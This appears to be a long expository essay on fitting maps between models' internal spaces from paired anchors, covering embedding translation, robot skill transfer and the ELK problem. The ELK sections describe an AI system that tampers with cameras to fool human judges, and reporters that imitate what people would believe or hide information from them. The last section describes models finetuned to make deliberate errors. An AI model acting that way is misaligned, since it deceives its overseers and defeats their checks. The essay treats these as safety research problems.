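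Random anchors may still be too similar to each other. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace them with weighted averages of paired examples. The training chooses weights that spread the anchors over the data and keep them from pointing in similar directions. Averaging also reduces the errors in individual pairs. They replace the cosine, too, with

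(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors in one network and Σ is their covariance matrix. If another network's vectors are Bx + c for some invertible matrix B, then B appears on both sides of Σ in the new covariance and cancels. The result is the same under any invertible linear map and shift, whereas the cosine tolerates only rotations, reflections and changes of scale.

With 300 anchors, these changes raised the score of a classifier trained on German reviews and tested on French ones from 67.4 to 92.2, close to the 93.8 of a classifier trained directly on the French network's vectors. These networks produce 768 numbers for each text, so 300 anchors left most of the dimensions uncovered, but this hardly affected the score. Deciding whether a review is favourable probably depends on only a few directions, which well-placed anchors can cover. A task with finer distinctions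 would need more directions. The method also uses more than 300 pairs, since each anchor can be an average of many pairs.

### A smaller class or a gentler fit

If a classifier already exists and takes ordinary vectors as input, it is easier to fit a map from one network to the other. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, compared several classes of maps, using about as many anchors as dimensions. An affine map is a linear map followed by a shift, so the affine maps include all the linear ones, and the linear maps include all the orthogonal ones. The table gives average accuracy over many pairs of networks:

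| | No map needed (same network) | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | 76% | 71% | 62% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Types of question | 87% | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 78% | 66% | 62% | 66% |

The linear maps did worst on every task, though the affine maps form a larger class and the orthogonal maps a smaller one. This is probably because Maiorca and colleagues fitted the linear maps by least squares, which reproduces nearly every error in the anchors when there are about as many anchors as dimensions. They fitted the affine maps by gradient descent, which tends to find the broad pattern before it fits such details. The orthogonal maps have only about half as many adjustable numbers as the linear ones. As with neural networks, the fitting method matters as well as the class. The results varied a lot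 between pairs of networks, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

### Maps fitted only on general text

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested current embedding models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings of a task's texts. Then they fitted an affine map from a second model to the first and gave the classifier the mapped embeddings. In one experiment the map's anchors were general texts from Wikipedia and the film site IMDB, which each model had embedded separately. In another they added 128 texts from the task itself. The table shows the range of accuracy over three pairs of models:

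| Task | First model's own embeddings | Map fitted on general text | With 128 texts from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| DBpedia (14 kinds of entry) | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62–78% | 45–64% | 49–73% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasize how much accuracy remains without any text from the task. They conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. Their best example is AG News, for which they quote 79–87%, although their table includes values as low as 71%. In eight of the twelve combinations, the mapped embeddings outperformed a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples.

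The DBpedia results support a less optimistic reading. For maps from OpenAI's model to Google's, accuracy was 98.6% when the anchors came from DBpedia and 53.5% when they were general text. So an affine map that works for DBpedia exists, but the general text didn't identify it. This comparison separates the effect of coverage from that of the map's form more clearly than the "multivitamins" test did. Topic alone is also a poor guide to coverage, since DBpedia takes its descriptions from Wikipedia.

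The improvement from 128 texts is striking because these embeddings have well over a thousand dimensions, and 128 pairs alone could fix the map in at most 128 of them. Presumably the general text had already determined the map well enough in most of the others, and the new pairs fixed it in the directions that distinguish a company from a school or a plant from an animal. On DBpedia, 64 texts were enough for 89–94%. Recovery was less complete for TREC, perhaps because neither encyclopedia articles nor film reviews contain many questions.

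Gorbett and Jana also connected models that generate text. They mapped the last internal states of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B into the space of Meta's Llama 3 8B and used Llama's output layer to produce the words. This combination answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70 for Qwen alone and 58 for Llama alone. The reverse combination, Llama's states with Qwen's output layer, answered 48 correctly. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text correlated at 0.90 with whether the two models split text into the same units.

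When Gorbett and Jana used states from the middle layers instead, accuracy was zero. They write that the maps still fitted 1.55 million training pairs to machine precision, with a residual of about 10⁻¹². They mention the residual to rule out a fault in the solver, so it probably measures how accurately the software solved its equations, not how well the maps fitted the pairs. A linear map from 3,584 dimensions cannot fit 1.55 million unrelated pairs that closely, and if the middle layers really were linearly related to twelve decimal places, the map should have worked on new questions too. The misfit at the anchors may therefore have been large. If it was, this result differs from what surgeons find with markers, where even a good fit at the anchors is a poor guide to the error elsewhere.

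The zero is also hard to interpret. By their description, the mapped state goes directly to the other model's output layer, which normally receives the final state and might not work even on its own model's middle-layer states. The test shows that these middle states cannot replace final ones, which is a weaker result than finding no linear relation between them.

### Using items that have no partner

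Separate collections of images and texts are often easier to get than pairs, and they can rule out some of the maps that fit every anchor. Suppose the anchors fix a map except for the sign of one axis. If most images have small positive values on that axis and a few have large negative ones, and the texts show the same lopsided pattern, only one sign makes the two collections match. If the values are symmetric about zero, both signs match equally well, and more unpaired data will not settle which is right.

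*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) applies this idea with 100 to 500 pairs. The first of the three steps in its method, AnchorDOT, describes every unpaired image by its similarities to the anchor images, and every unpaired caption by its similarities to the anchor captions. These lists of similarities are comparable because the same position in each refers to the same pair.

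The second step matches the collections. Let C_ij be 1 minus the similarity between the lists for image i and caption j. The method chooses weights π_ij that minimize

Σ C_ij π_ij − ε H(π)

where H is the entropy of the weights, which keeps them from being too concentrated, and ε sets how much that counts. Every image must give out the same total weight, and every caption must receive the same total. Without this condition, a few captions tend to become the nearest neighbour of a great many images, a common problem in high dimensions. In the last step, two small networks learn to reproduce the matches, so that they can place new images and captions in a common space.

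Kordes and Dorent tested the method with 400 new photographs and their captions. With 500 pairs alone, the networks ranked the right caption first for 22% of the photographs. Adding about 29,000 unpaired items raised this to 37%. The figure rose from 15% to 29% on a second set of photographs, and from 16% to 22% on molecules with written descriptions. A rival method that starts from a linear map did about as well on photographs and slightly worse on molecules. The gain from adding unpaired items was practically the same whether or not the unpaired images and captions came from the same original pairs. This gain shrank as the number of pairs grew, and had almost disappeared at about 8,000 pairs.

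Requiring equal totals also means assuming that both collections come from the same population, as Kordes and Dorent acknowledge. If half of the images show dogs and half show cats, but 70% of the captions describe dogs, the method has to assign at least a fifth of the total weight to matches between cat images and dog captions. Anchors would reduce this error only if they had enough influence to override the equal-totals requirement.

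Except for some photographs from ImageNet, all the test photographs and molecules came from the same datasets as the anchors. Kordes and Dorent found that the networks classified the ImageNet photographs correctly about 90–94% of the time, but the seven classes (cat, dog, man, woman, mountain, shore and snow) are also common subjects in the training photographs. The results show that unpaired data improve a mapping where such data are plentiful, but they don't show what happens beyond those data.

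### How much geometry models share

Methods that need no pairs rely entirely on the two spaces having the same shape. Several worked for word vectors in different languages, but when Kordes and Dorent tried such methods on their image and text networks, the results were close to random. Comparing the distances within each collection did not improve AnchorDOT either.

This is surprising if models are converging on a common geometry, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposed. It argued that as models become more capable, their internal vectors increasingly reflect the same statistical picture of the world, even if one model learns from images and another from text. If that picture included the distances between items, a few anchors would be enough to align any two good models, even far from those anchors.

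Some of the evidence that models converge came from the way researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures give deeper or wider networks higher scores even when the networks are no more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling which items were paired across the two models. Most of the convergence in global measures then disappeared. Image and text models still agreed substantially on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

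Even the agreement on neighbours may be limited. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that this agreement falls as the collection of items grows. Image and text models agree about broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but less well about the order of items within a category. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to the measurement, because agreement on ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a terrier might be any dogs. In a very large one, they would be other terriers in similar poses, and a caption rarely mentions the pose.

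Researchers also disagree about whether language and image models still agree more as they become more capable. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that this trend has stopped among recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both find that image and text models agree less with each other than models of the same kind do. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of local neighbours with global similarity changes both the scale and the kind of agreement, and it measures relations and distances separately at both scales.

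Two models can agree on which items are close to each other but differ in the distances between them, and this matters when fitting a map. Suppose one model places five items on a line at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and another places the same items at 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. For every item, both models rank the other four in the same order of closeness. But a straight line fitted to the first two pairs puts the last item at 31 instead of 81. Comparing the neighbour rankings would not reveal this error, but a single anchor at the far end would.

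## Carrying a skill from one robot's states to another's

Two robot arms may share some skills, such as reaching for an object, even though no list pairs the joint angles of one with those of the other. Researchers can match the states that the robots pass through as they perform the same task, then use the match to give one robot a skill that only the other has. The shared tasks are the anchors, although each supplies a sequence of states instead of a single pair.

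Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

### Arms with three and four links

In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robot arms, one with three links and another with four. Each arm's state was a list of its joint angles and velocities. Translating one arm's states directly into the other's is difficult because the extra joint lets the longer arm hold its hand in the same place in many postures. They instead trained two networks, f and g, which turn the states of the two arms into a common list of features.

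Both arms first performed a shared skill, and the researchers paired the states that the arms reached at the same time step, on the assumption that they worked at about the same pace. For each pair (s, t), the training minimizes

|f(s) − g(t)| + |s − D₁(f(s))| + |t − D₂(g(t))|

The first term pulls the features of paired states together. D₁ and D₂ are networks trained to reconstruct the original states from the features. Without them, f and g could send every state to zero, which would fit every pair perfectly but be useless.

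The three-link arm then demonstrated a new skill. The four-link arm learned the skill by trial and error, with an extra incentive to keep its features close to those of the demonstration. In the main test, it had to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. Its own reward depended only on how far it had pressed the button, so nothing in that reward told it to reach for the button in the first place. Two further tests used a different kind of arm and camera images:

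| New task | Difference between the arms | Shared tasks | Best success rate without transfer, in 75 rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Three or four links | Reach, insert a peg, move a block | 0.0% |
| Pull a block | Motors at the joints or tendons | Reach | 4.2% |
| Push a block, using images | Three or four links | Reach | 7.1% |

With transfer, the arm pressed the button almost every time after 7 rounds. A linear method needed about four times as much experience to reach a 60% success rate. The right class of map was hard to choose in advance. One nonlinear alternative pulled the block about as well as the networks did but failed completely at pressing the button.

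Features learned from all three shared tasks worked significantly better on the button task than features learned from any one of them. More tasks may have ruled out more wrong maps, but the gain could also come from having more pairs.

Gupta and colleagues did not measure how far the arm's postures in the new tasks were from those in the shared tasks. The networks f and g received only the arm's own state, not the position of the button. An arm that has reached for many targets may already have passed through most of the postures it needs for pressing a button, so the mapping may have received familiar inputs even though the task was new.

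A wrong mapping would also have done limited harm in these tests, because the arm still received its own reward for pressing the button. A robot rewarded only through the mapping would have no such correction. The researchers suggest gradually weakening the incentive to copy, since imperfect pairs can interfere once the arm performs well.

### Matching the left halves of two corridors

An alignment of two decision processes consists of a map φ from the states of one to the states of the other and a map ψ between their actions. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, and write T_A(s, a) for the state that robot A reaches from s by action a. The alignment must satisfy

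φ(T_A(s, a)) = T_B(φ(s), ψ(a))

so acting and then translating gives the same state as translating and then acting. Mathematicians say that such a map commutes with the transitions. The alignment must also turn good behavior into good behavior, so that a policy that is optimal for A is optimal for B after translation. Two processes are alignable if such maps exist. Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning*, use a related condition, in which both processes map into a third one that reproduces the transitions and rewards of each.

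In a simple example, robot A moves along a corridor with six places, numbered 1 to 6, using the commands "left" and "right". Robot B moves along a corridor with places a to f, using command P to move one place towards a and Q to move one place towards f. The intended mapping sends 1 to a, 2 to b and so on, but the learning program has to infer this from the robots' behavior.

In the first shared task, each robot starts next to the second place and steps onto it. Two alignments of the left halves fit:

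| | 1 | 2 | 3 | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | a | b | c | P | Q |
| Mirrored | c | b | a | Q | P |

In the second task, each robot walks from the third place to the first. The mirrored alignment translates A's path 3, 2, 1 into a, b, c, which ends at the wrong place for B. Only the intended alignment works for both tasks. If A had once tried to walk through the wall at 1, that would also have ruled out the mirrored alignment, because A would have stayed in place while B moved from c to d. But expert demonstrations rarely include such mistakes.

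### A reward in the right half

The shared tasks have now fixed the left halves completely, but neither robot has visited the right half of its corridor. There are six ways to match the remaining places one to one, and all of them fit the shared tasks. Suppose A's owner puts a reward at 6, and B gets the same reward at the place that the mapping assigns to 6:

| Counterparts of 4, 5 and 6 | B's reward is at | First of A's steps that B's does not match |
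|---|---|---|
| d, e, f | f | None |
| d, f, e | e | 4 to 5 |
| e, d, f | f | 3 to 4 |
| e, f, d | d | 3 to 4 |
| f, d, e | e | 3 to 4 |
| f, e, d | d | 3 to 4 |

Four of the six mappings put the reward in the wrong place. With the second mapping, B stops one place short of the end and collects the full translated reward. More shared tasks in the left halves would not exclude any of these mappings. If several of A's places could have the same counterpart, the number of mappings that fit would rise from 6 to 216.

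The outcome differs if B receives A's policy instead of A's reward. To reach 6, A chooses "right" everywhere, so B chooses Q everywhere and reaches f under all six mappings. A wrong mapping can therefore go unnoticed while a robot copies behavior, and cause trouble only when someone uses it to translate a goal. A single robot can have a similar problem if two possible goals coincide throughout its training.

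### What the dynamics add

In the last column of the table, the map must also commute with the transitions in the right halves. A moves from 3 to 4 when it goes right, and B moves from c to d when it uses Q. Since 3 corresponds to c, 4 must correspond to d. The same argument determines where 5 and 6 map, so only the intended mapping remains.

Unlike a limit on slope, this constraint does not weaken with distance as long as the dynamics are known exactly. With learned dynamics, errors can accumulate along the chain. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, all the steps in a chain of twenty would be right only about 36% of the time.

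This also requires knowing how the robots move in the right halves, because a model trained only on the left halves would itself have to extrapolate there. Both robots therefore have to explore the right halves, though they don't need a common task there.

*Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020) uses this kind of constraint to learn from unpaired data. It first trains a model that predicts the next state in one domain from the current state and action. It then looks for maps under which translated steps agree with the model's predictions. The model has to stay fixed during the second stage, because otherwise it and the map could both learn to output zero and agree perfectly. Gupta and colleagues used reconstruction to prevent the same kind of collapse.

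### Where symmetry leaves a tie

Requiring a mapping to agree with the dynamics does not determine how it matches symmetric places. Suppose the right half of each corridor is replaced with two identical alcoves. From place 3, A can go "up" into one alcove or "down" into the other. From c, B can enter its upper alcove with command R or its lower one with S. None of the shared tasks has used these commands. A mapping that matches A's upper alcove with B's upper alcove and "up" with R commutes with every transition. So does one that matches A's upper alcove with B's lower alcove and "up" with S, but it moves a reward in A's upper alcove to B's lower one.

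More data about the robots' movements cannot break this tie, but one shared task with its goal in an alcove would, and so would a difference between the alcoves, such as one being deeper. De Blanc's agent kept the same actions and sensors through its ontological crisis, which let it tell left from right. Two robots with different bodies may have nothing like that in common.

The number of anchors needed also depends on how flexible the map between actions is. Suppose each corridor has ten such forks. If "up" must correspond to the same command at every fork, a shared task at one fork determines the correspondence at all ten. If the correspondence can differ from fork to fork, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible alignments, and the shared task still leaves 512.

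In Watahiki and colleagues' method, the network that turns a shared action into a command for a particular robot also receives that robot's state, so the same action can produce different commands in different states. Real arms need some dependence on state, since the torque that raises a hand depends on the arm's posture. But an anchor in one part of the state space may then constrain the actions elsewhere less.

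### Learning an alignment without pairs

Gupta and colleagues needed pairs of states, which they matched by timing. Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues use demonstrations that are neither paired nor synchronized in *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations* (2021). In one example, the expert is a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and a differently built robot called HalfCheetah has to imitate it. They describe a 2020 framework by Kim and others that also works without pairs but needs the expert's actions and an expert policy to consult during training. Their own method needs only the states the expert passes through.

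Raychaudhuri and colleagues train a network ψ to translate the expert's states into the imitator's. They train a second network to distinguish translated steps from real ones, and train ψ to make that network misclassify them. They point out that this alone could produce an arbitrary permutation of the states, as long as the translated steps have the right overall distribution. They therefore train a map φ in the other direction and penalize the difference between an expert state s and φ(ψ(s)), which is zero when φ recovers s exactly.

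This penalty, called cycle-consistency, discourages maps that merge different states. It does not rule out the mirrored corridor, because swapping 1 and 3 and then swapping them back returns every state to itself. Raychaudhuri and colleagues recognize a similar problem, in which the maps may translate a step at the beginning of a task into one at the end, and back again, without penalty.

To prevent this, they estimate how close each state is to the end of its task and require the translated state to be equally close. This would not help in the first corridor task, because 1 and 3 are both one step from the goal. In the second task, it would rule out the mirrored alignment, which sends A's starting place to B's goal. This requirement can exclude some wrong alignments, but only if the tasks are asymmetric enough.

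Once ψ has translated the expert's demonstrations of a new task, another network infers which actions would produce the translated steps, and the imitator learns from the result. Raychaudhuri and colleagues also adjust ψ on these new demonstrations to avoid overfitting the shared tasks. The adjustment can reach states that the shared tasks never visited, but it checks only the round trip and the timing, so it can still leave a symmetric pair of states swapped.

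Watahiki and colleagues do not translate one robot's states into the other's at all. Their method has three parts:

- An encoder turns either robot's state into a shared representation.
- A common policy chooses a shared action.
- A decoder turns that action into a command for the robot in question.

The encoder, decoder and common policy are all trained to imitate experts on the shared tasks with both robots. For a new task, the encoder and decoder are frozen and only the common policy is trained, using the first robot. The second robot can then use the updated policy without practicing the new task.

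Imitation alone does not guarantee that similar states of the two robots have similar representations. In one of Watahiki and colleagues' maze tests, the two domains differed only in the format of the states and actions, yet imitation alone organized each domain's states separately. They therefore add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two robots' encoded states and is zero when the distributions are identical.

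Matching distributions cannot reveal a swap between the two ends of a symmetric region, as with unpaired images and texts. The imitation term may reveal the swap if the shared tasks require different behavior at the two ends. Watahiki and colleagues found imitation necessary for alignment. When the new task was similar to the shared ones, imitation gave some transfer even without a penalty for mismatched distributions.

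### New tasks and new states

A robot can do a new task without entering new states. Watahiki and colleagues report that their method adapts better than earlier ones to tasks outside the training distribution, but they expect the common policy to transfer only while the states stay within the distribution that the alignment phase covered. In the corridors, we could expect transfer to walking from 1 to 3 if the shared tasks had only involved walking from 3 to 1, but not to a goal at 6.

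*UniLatent* (2026) also changes the robot's body more than the region of states. It trains a policy on 300 demonstrations by a Franka Panda arm and transfers it to two other arms, xArm7 and Sawyer, without further training. The anchors are rendered pairs, about 100,000 generic ones and 10,000 from the task. The task, the camera and the rest of the scene are the same for all three arms.

This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the body, and rendered pairs are much easier to produce than demonstrations on a second robot. But the 10,000 task-specific pairs put anchors where the policy will be used, so the policy's success with them is evidence only that the alignment works for a new body on a task the pairs cover. Testing whether the alignment extrapolates to a new task would require fitting it to the generic pairs alone and checking that those pairs don't already resemble the new task.

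*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, treats transfer between bodies as a special case of generalization outside the training distribution. It says this transfer remains a significant challenge, especially between very different machines, such as a stationary arm and one on a mobile base. But a mapping fitted to shared tasks can be as unreliable for a familiar pair of robots as for a new pair if the goal lies somewhere neither robot went during alignment. Researchers could test this by keeping both robots out of part of their workspace during the shared tasks and then placing a goal there.

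## A vault, a camera and two ways to answer

Somebody can test whether the match between two robots holds in an unexplored corridor by sending a robot down it. Sometimes, though, the people who supply the anchors cannot check a mapping, because they cannot tell what the right output is. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes such a case.

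A diamond lies in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and a computer system called the SmartVault runs the machinery to protect it. The system's core is a trained model called the predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a plan, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the system carries out the plan. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for plans with high scores. The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a false picture in front of the lens, since either would produce good footage. More cameras would make this harder, but a sophisticated enough plan could deceive those too.

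To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output network that receives this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The anchors are cases that people have watched and labelled. A weak system runs the vault in these cases, so people can follow everything that happens.

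### The same labels from two reporters

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows that show which depend on which, and inference means working out the likely values of the unobserved variables. The two nets may look very different. The person's might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

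The *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. In this example, it finds the points that contain diamond and looks up which of the person's locations they belong to. The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the footage, including the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The cases below show where their answers to the question about the pedestal differ:

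| What happens | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber gives up and leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| The robber tapes a photograph over the lens, leaving its edge visible, and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal | None | No | Yes |
| The lights fail and the robber takes the diamond in the dark | None | No | Can't tell |

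Both reporters fit all three labels, so training error cannot distinguish them. If a perfect fake got into the training data, the person would label it "yes", and that wrong label would favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. They reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation, even an unlikely one, in which it would produce the human simulator. They count only failures where the question is clear, the answer is definitely wrong, and the predictor's success depends on the truth.

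### Better-informed labels

One remedy is to let a person run the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is "no", so a reporter that imitates this observer now makes an error in training. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, makes no such error, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

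People could learn the physics first, with help from other AI systems. Christiano and colleagues grant that these helpers might be honest and competent. They object that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error, may learn facts with less computation than any process people can follow. Teaching people everything the predictor represents might then take far more computation than training the predictor did, and the researchers want a method that adds only a little computation. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", and then they would again need a translation.

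Each remedy enlarges the anchored region, but a human simulator can still fit every anchor by imitating better-informed people. Labels would help most where the reporters that fit every anchor disagree, but even well-informed people get those cases wrong.

### Penalties on the reporter

Training could instead penalize some feature of the unwanted reporter, such as its complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms.

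However, the size of the human simulator depends only on how people reason, while the size of the translator depends on the predictor. Suppose that a description of human reasoning takes 10 megabytes and the translation takes 1, so the penalty selects the translator. If a later predictor works with atoms and fields instead of solid objects, the translation might take 100 megabytes and the description of human reasoning still 10, so the penalty selects the human simulator. These figures are invented, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the size of the translation. Lewis's natural properties might still favour the translator, but this kind of penalty measures the length of the translation, not how natural the concept is.

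A penalty on computing time meets a similar objection. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer could take longer than imitating a person. The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that a training set could exploit this if its problems were hard enough for the human simulator but not hard for the predictor. An encrypted message in the footage wouldn't work, because neither reporter could decode it.

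The predictor computes the footage last, so the training could also penalize reporters that rely on late results. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. But a robber might first rig the camera to show an untouched diamond, and go ahead only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it is safe is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point gets a smaller penalty than the translator.

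A translation also works with only one predictor. It might test whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would mean nothing in another net. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that outputs footage in the same format. A penalty on the number of predictors a reporter works with might exclude this simulator, but a modified version could avoid the penalty by checking that it is connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. The check requires a stored description of the predictor, which can be short even if the predictor is enormous, because trillions of simulated atoms may follow a few laws.

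Finally, people could compare answers across inputs. If two plans are almost identical but only one leaves a visible trace of tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. To pass such checks, an unwanted reporter would have to give consistent answers across all the inputs people might compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, since people normally rely on simplicity to choose between consistent accounts. But finding them might take more computation than translating, and they call their argument "very far from watertight".

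Most of these counterexamples assume that translating is harder than imitating a person. Nobody has measured how hard either is. If a predictor uses concepts close to people's own, a plain penalty on complexity may be enough. In the report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Proposals from a prize contest

In the two months after the report appeared, its publisher, the Alignment Research Center, invited proposals from the public and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* explains that a proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples published so far. A prize therefore did not mean that the method worked, and the organisation has a further counterexample to each main family of proposals.

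One winning proposal used a smoothness prior. A robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the untouched room, then steals the diamond. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter of a second and so on, until the tenth attempt, when it goes up between two frames of the footage. The world hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, and the direct translator answers "no" both times, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". A penalty on sudden changes would therefore favour the translator, provided that a small change in the world is also a small change in the predictor's state. If the predictor stores information as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state but may represent a large change in the world. The correct translation then has to change suddenly too, so the penalty counts against it.

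Other proposals start with a predictor so simple that translating is the easiest way to answer. The predictor then improves in small steps, and training changes the reporter as little as possible at each step. Dynamics similarly extended the match between the two robots along their corridors, one place at a time. This approach can fail if the predictor acquires a second way of predicting, which at first has little influence on its output. Translating that part requires a whole new set of rules all at once, and imitating a person there may be easier. The reporter might then translate in some cases and imitate a person in others, depending on how the predictor worked out what it represents.

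The table lists four more families:

| Requirement | Why it might favour the translator | How an unwanted reporter could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers should vary with the predictor's state | A hidden theft changes the translator's answer but not the human simulator's | It uses the state as a random number to choose among accounts that people would accept |
| Answers should help another AI system guess the predictor's state | True answers carry information about the state | It encodes the information in answers that people cannot check |
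| A compressed version of the state should answer questions but not reveal the footage | The human simulator needs the footage | The compression step imitates a person and keeps only the resulting answers |
| After someone alters the state to change one answer, the other answers should change sensibly | The variables that the translator reads have effects later in the computation | It treats an alteration in one fixed place as an instruction about which answers to give |

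The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the compression and the more elaborate codes might take too much computation in practice, so these counterexamples need a further pessimistic assumption.

### One new case in every round

The Alignment Forum post that prompted the question about the reassembled diamond asks whether any automatic method could come with a guarantee. Its authors suppose that a method receives correct labels for a limited set of easy cases and always produces a reporter with two properties:

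- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The new "yes" must be correct, because the reporter never wrongly answers "yes". One can add that case to the easy set, train a new predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method again. A group of such reporters that answers "yes" whenever any member does also never wrongly answers "yes". If useful predictors never run out, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

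The authors find this hard to believe. The first labels concerned plain facts, but the final reporter would have to apply words like "diamond" in circumstances nobody has imagined. People decide how to extend a word partly by what they care about, and the labels contained no information about that. The authors have found no formal contradiction, but they have not shown that the process converges either.

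In the comments, one of them gives the example of a robotic surgeon that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All the organs work, but the dog can no longer use any food on Earth, so it starves. A reporter trained on ordinary dogs should not extrapolate to this one when asked whether the dog is healthy. But the same operation would not harm a diamond, and moving or turning a dog would not harm the dog. He argues that a method would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds to distinguish the harmful change from the harmless ones. Geometry does not help, because a reflection preserves every distance within the dog. A similarity measure based on those distances would place the mirrored dog exactly as close to the anchors as the original.

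One objection is that a method can gain cases in every round without ever reaching all of them. If the easy set runs from 0 to 1 on some scale, successive rounds might extend it to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never past 2. One reader suggests that, under fairly weak assumptions, the labels determine a limited set of further cases in this way. The authors could answer that the method should then also work on the whole set from 0 to 2, since they assume a useful predictor for every larger easy set. But another reader points out that this assumption becomes stronger with every difficult case added. Anyone who doubts that a method could settle such cases can reject the assumption at the start.

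Iteration also adds no information about what people value. After the first round, the method produces the new labels, and new sensor data describe the world, not anyone's preferences. If the final reporter extends "diamond" as people would wish, the assumed guarantee must already have contained the information needed to do so. One commenter gives much the same answer when asked where the information came from. The puzzle is then a reason to doubt the guarantee, but it is not the impossibility result the authors were looking for.

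A reporter could also leave ambiguous questions unanswered. A planner can look for plans that leave the diamond plainly on its pedestal, so it never needs an answer about a diamond that someone has ground to dust. The authors reply that recognizing an ambiguous case takes knowledge of people's values. Somebody who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog. A rule against mirror images would deal with this example, but they expect any such rule to miss other harmful changes. A more cautious reporter could decline to answer in every case that involves rearranged molecules, whether in dogs or diamonds. That would rule out some harmless plans, which may be acceptable.

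The iteration also needs an absolute guarantee. If each round independently had a 1% chance of producing a wrong "yes", a hundred rounds would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and later rounds would use that wrong answer as an anchor. A method with that error rate could still be useful for a single round.

### Alice's questions and Bob's

Researchers cannot test a reporter on questions that nobody can answer, but they can train it on easy questions and test it on hard ones whose answers they have held back. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They finetuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as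 in 68 + 57 = 225. Finetuning eight base models on each of twelve tasks produced 96 such "quirky" models.

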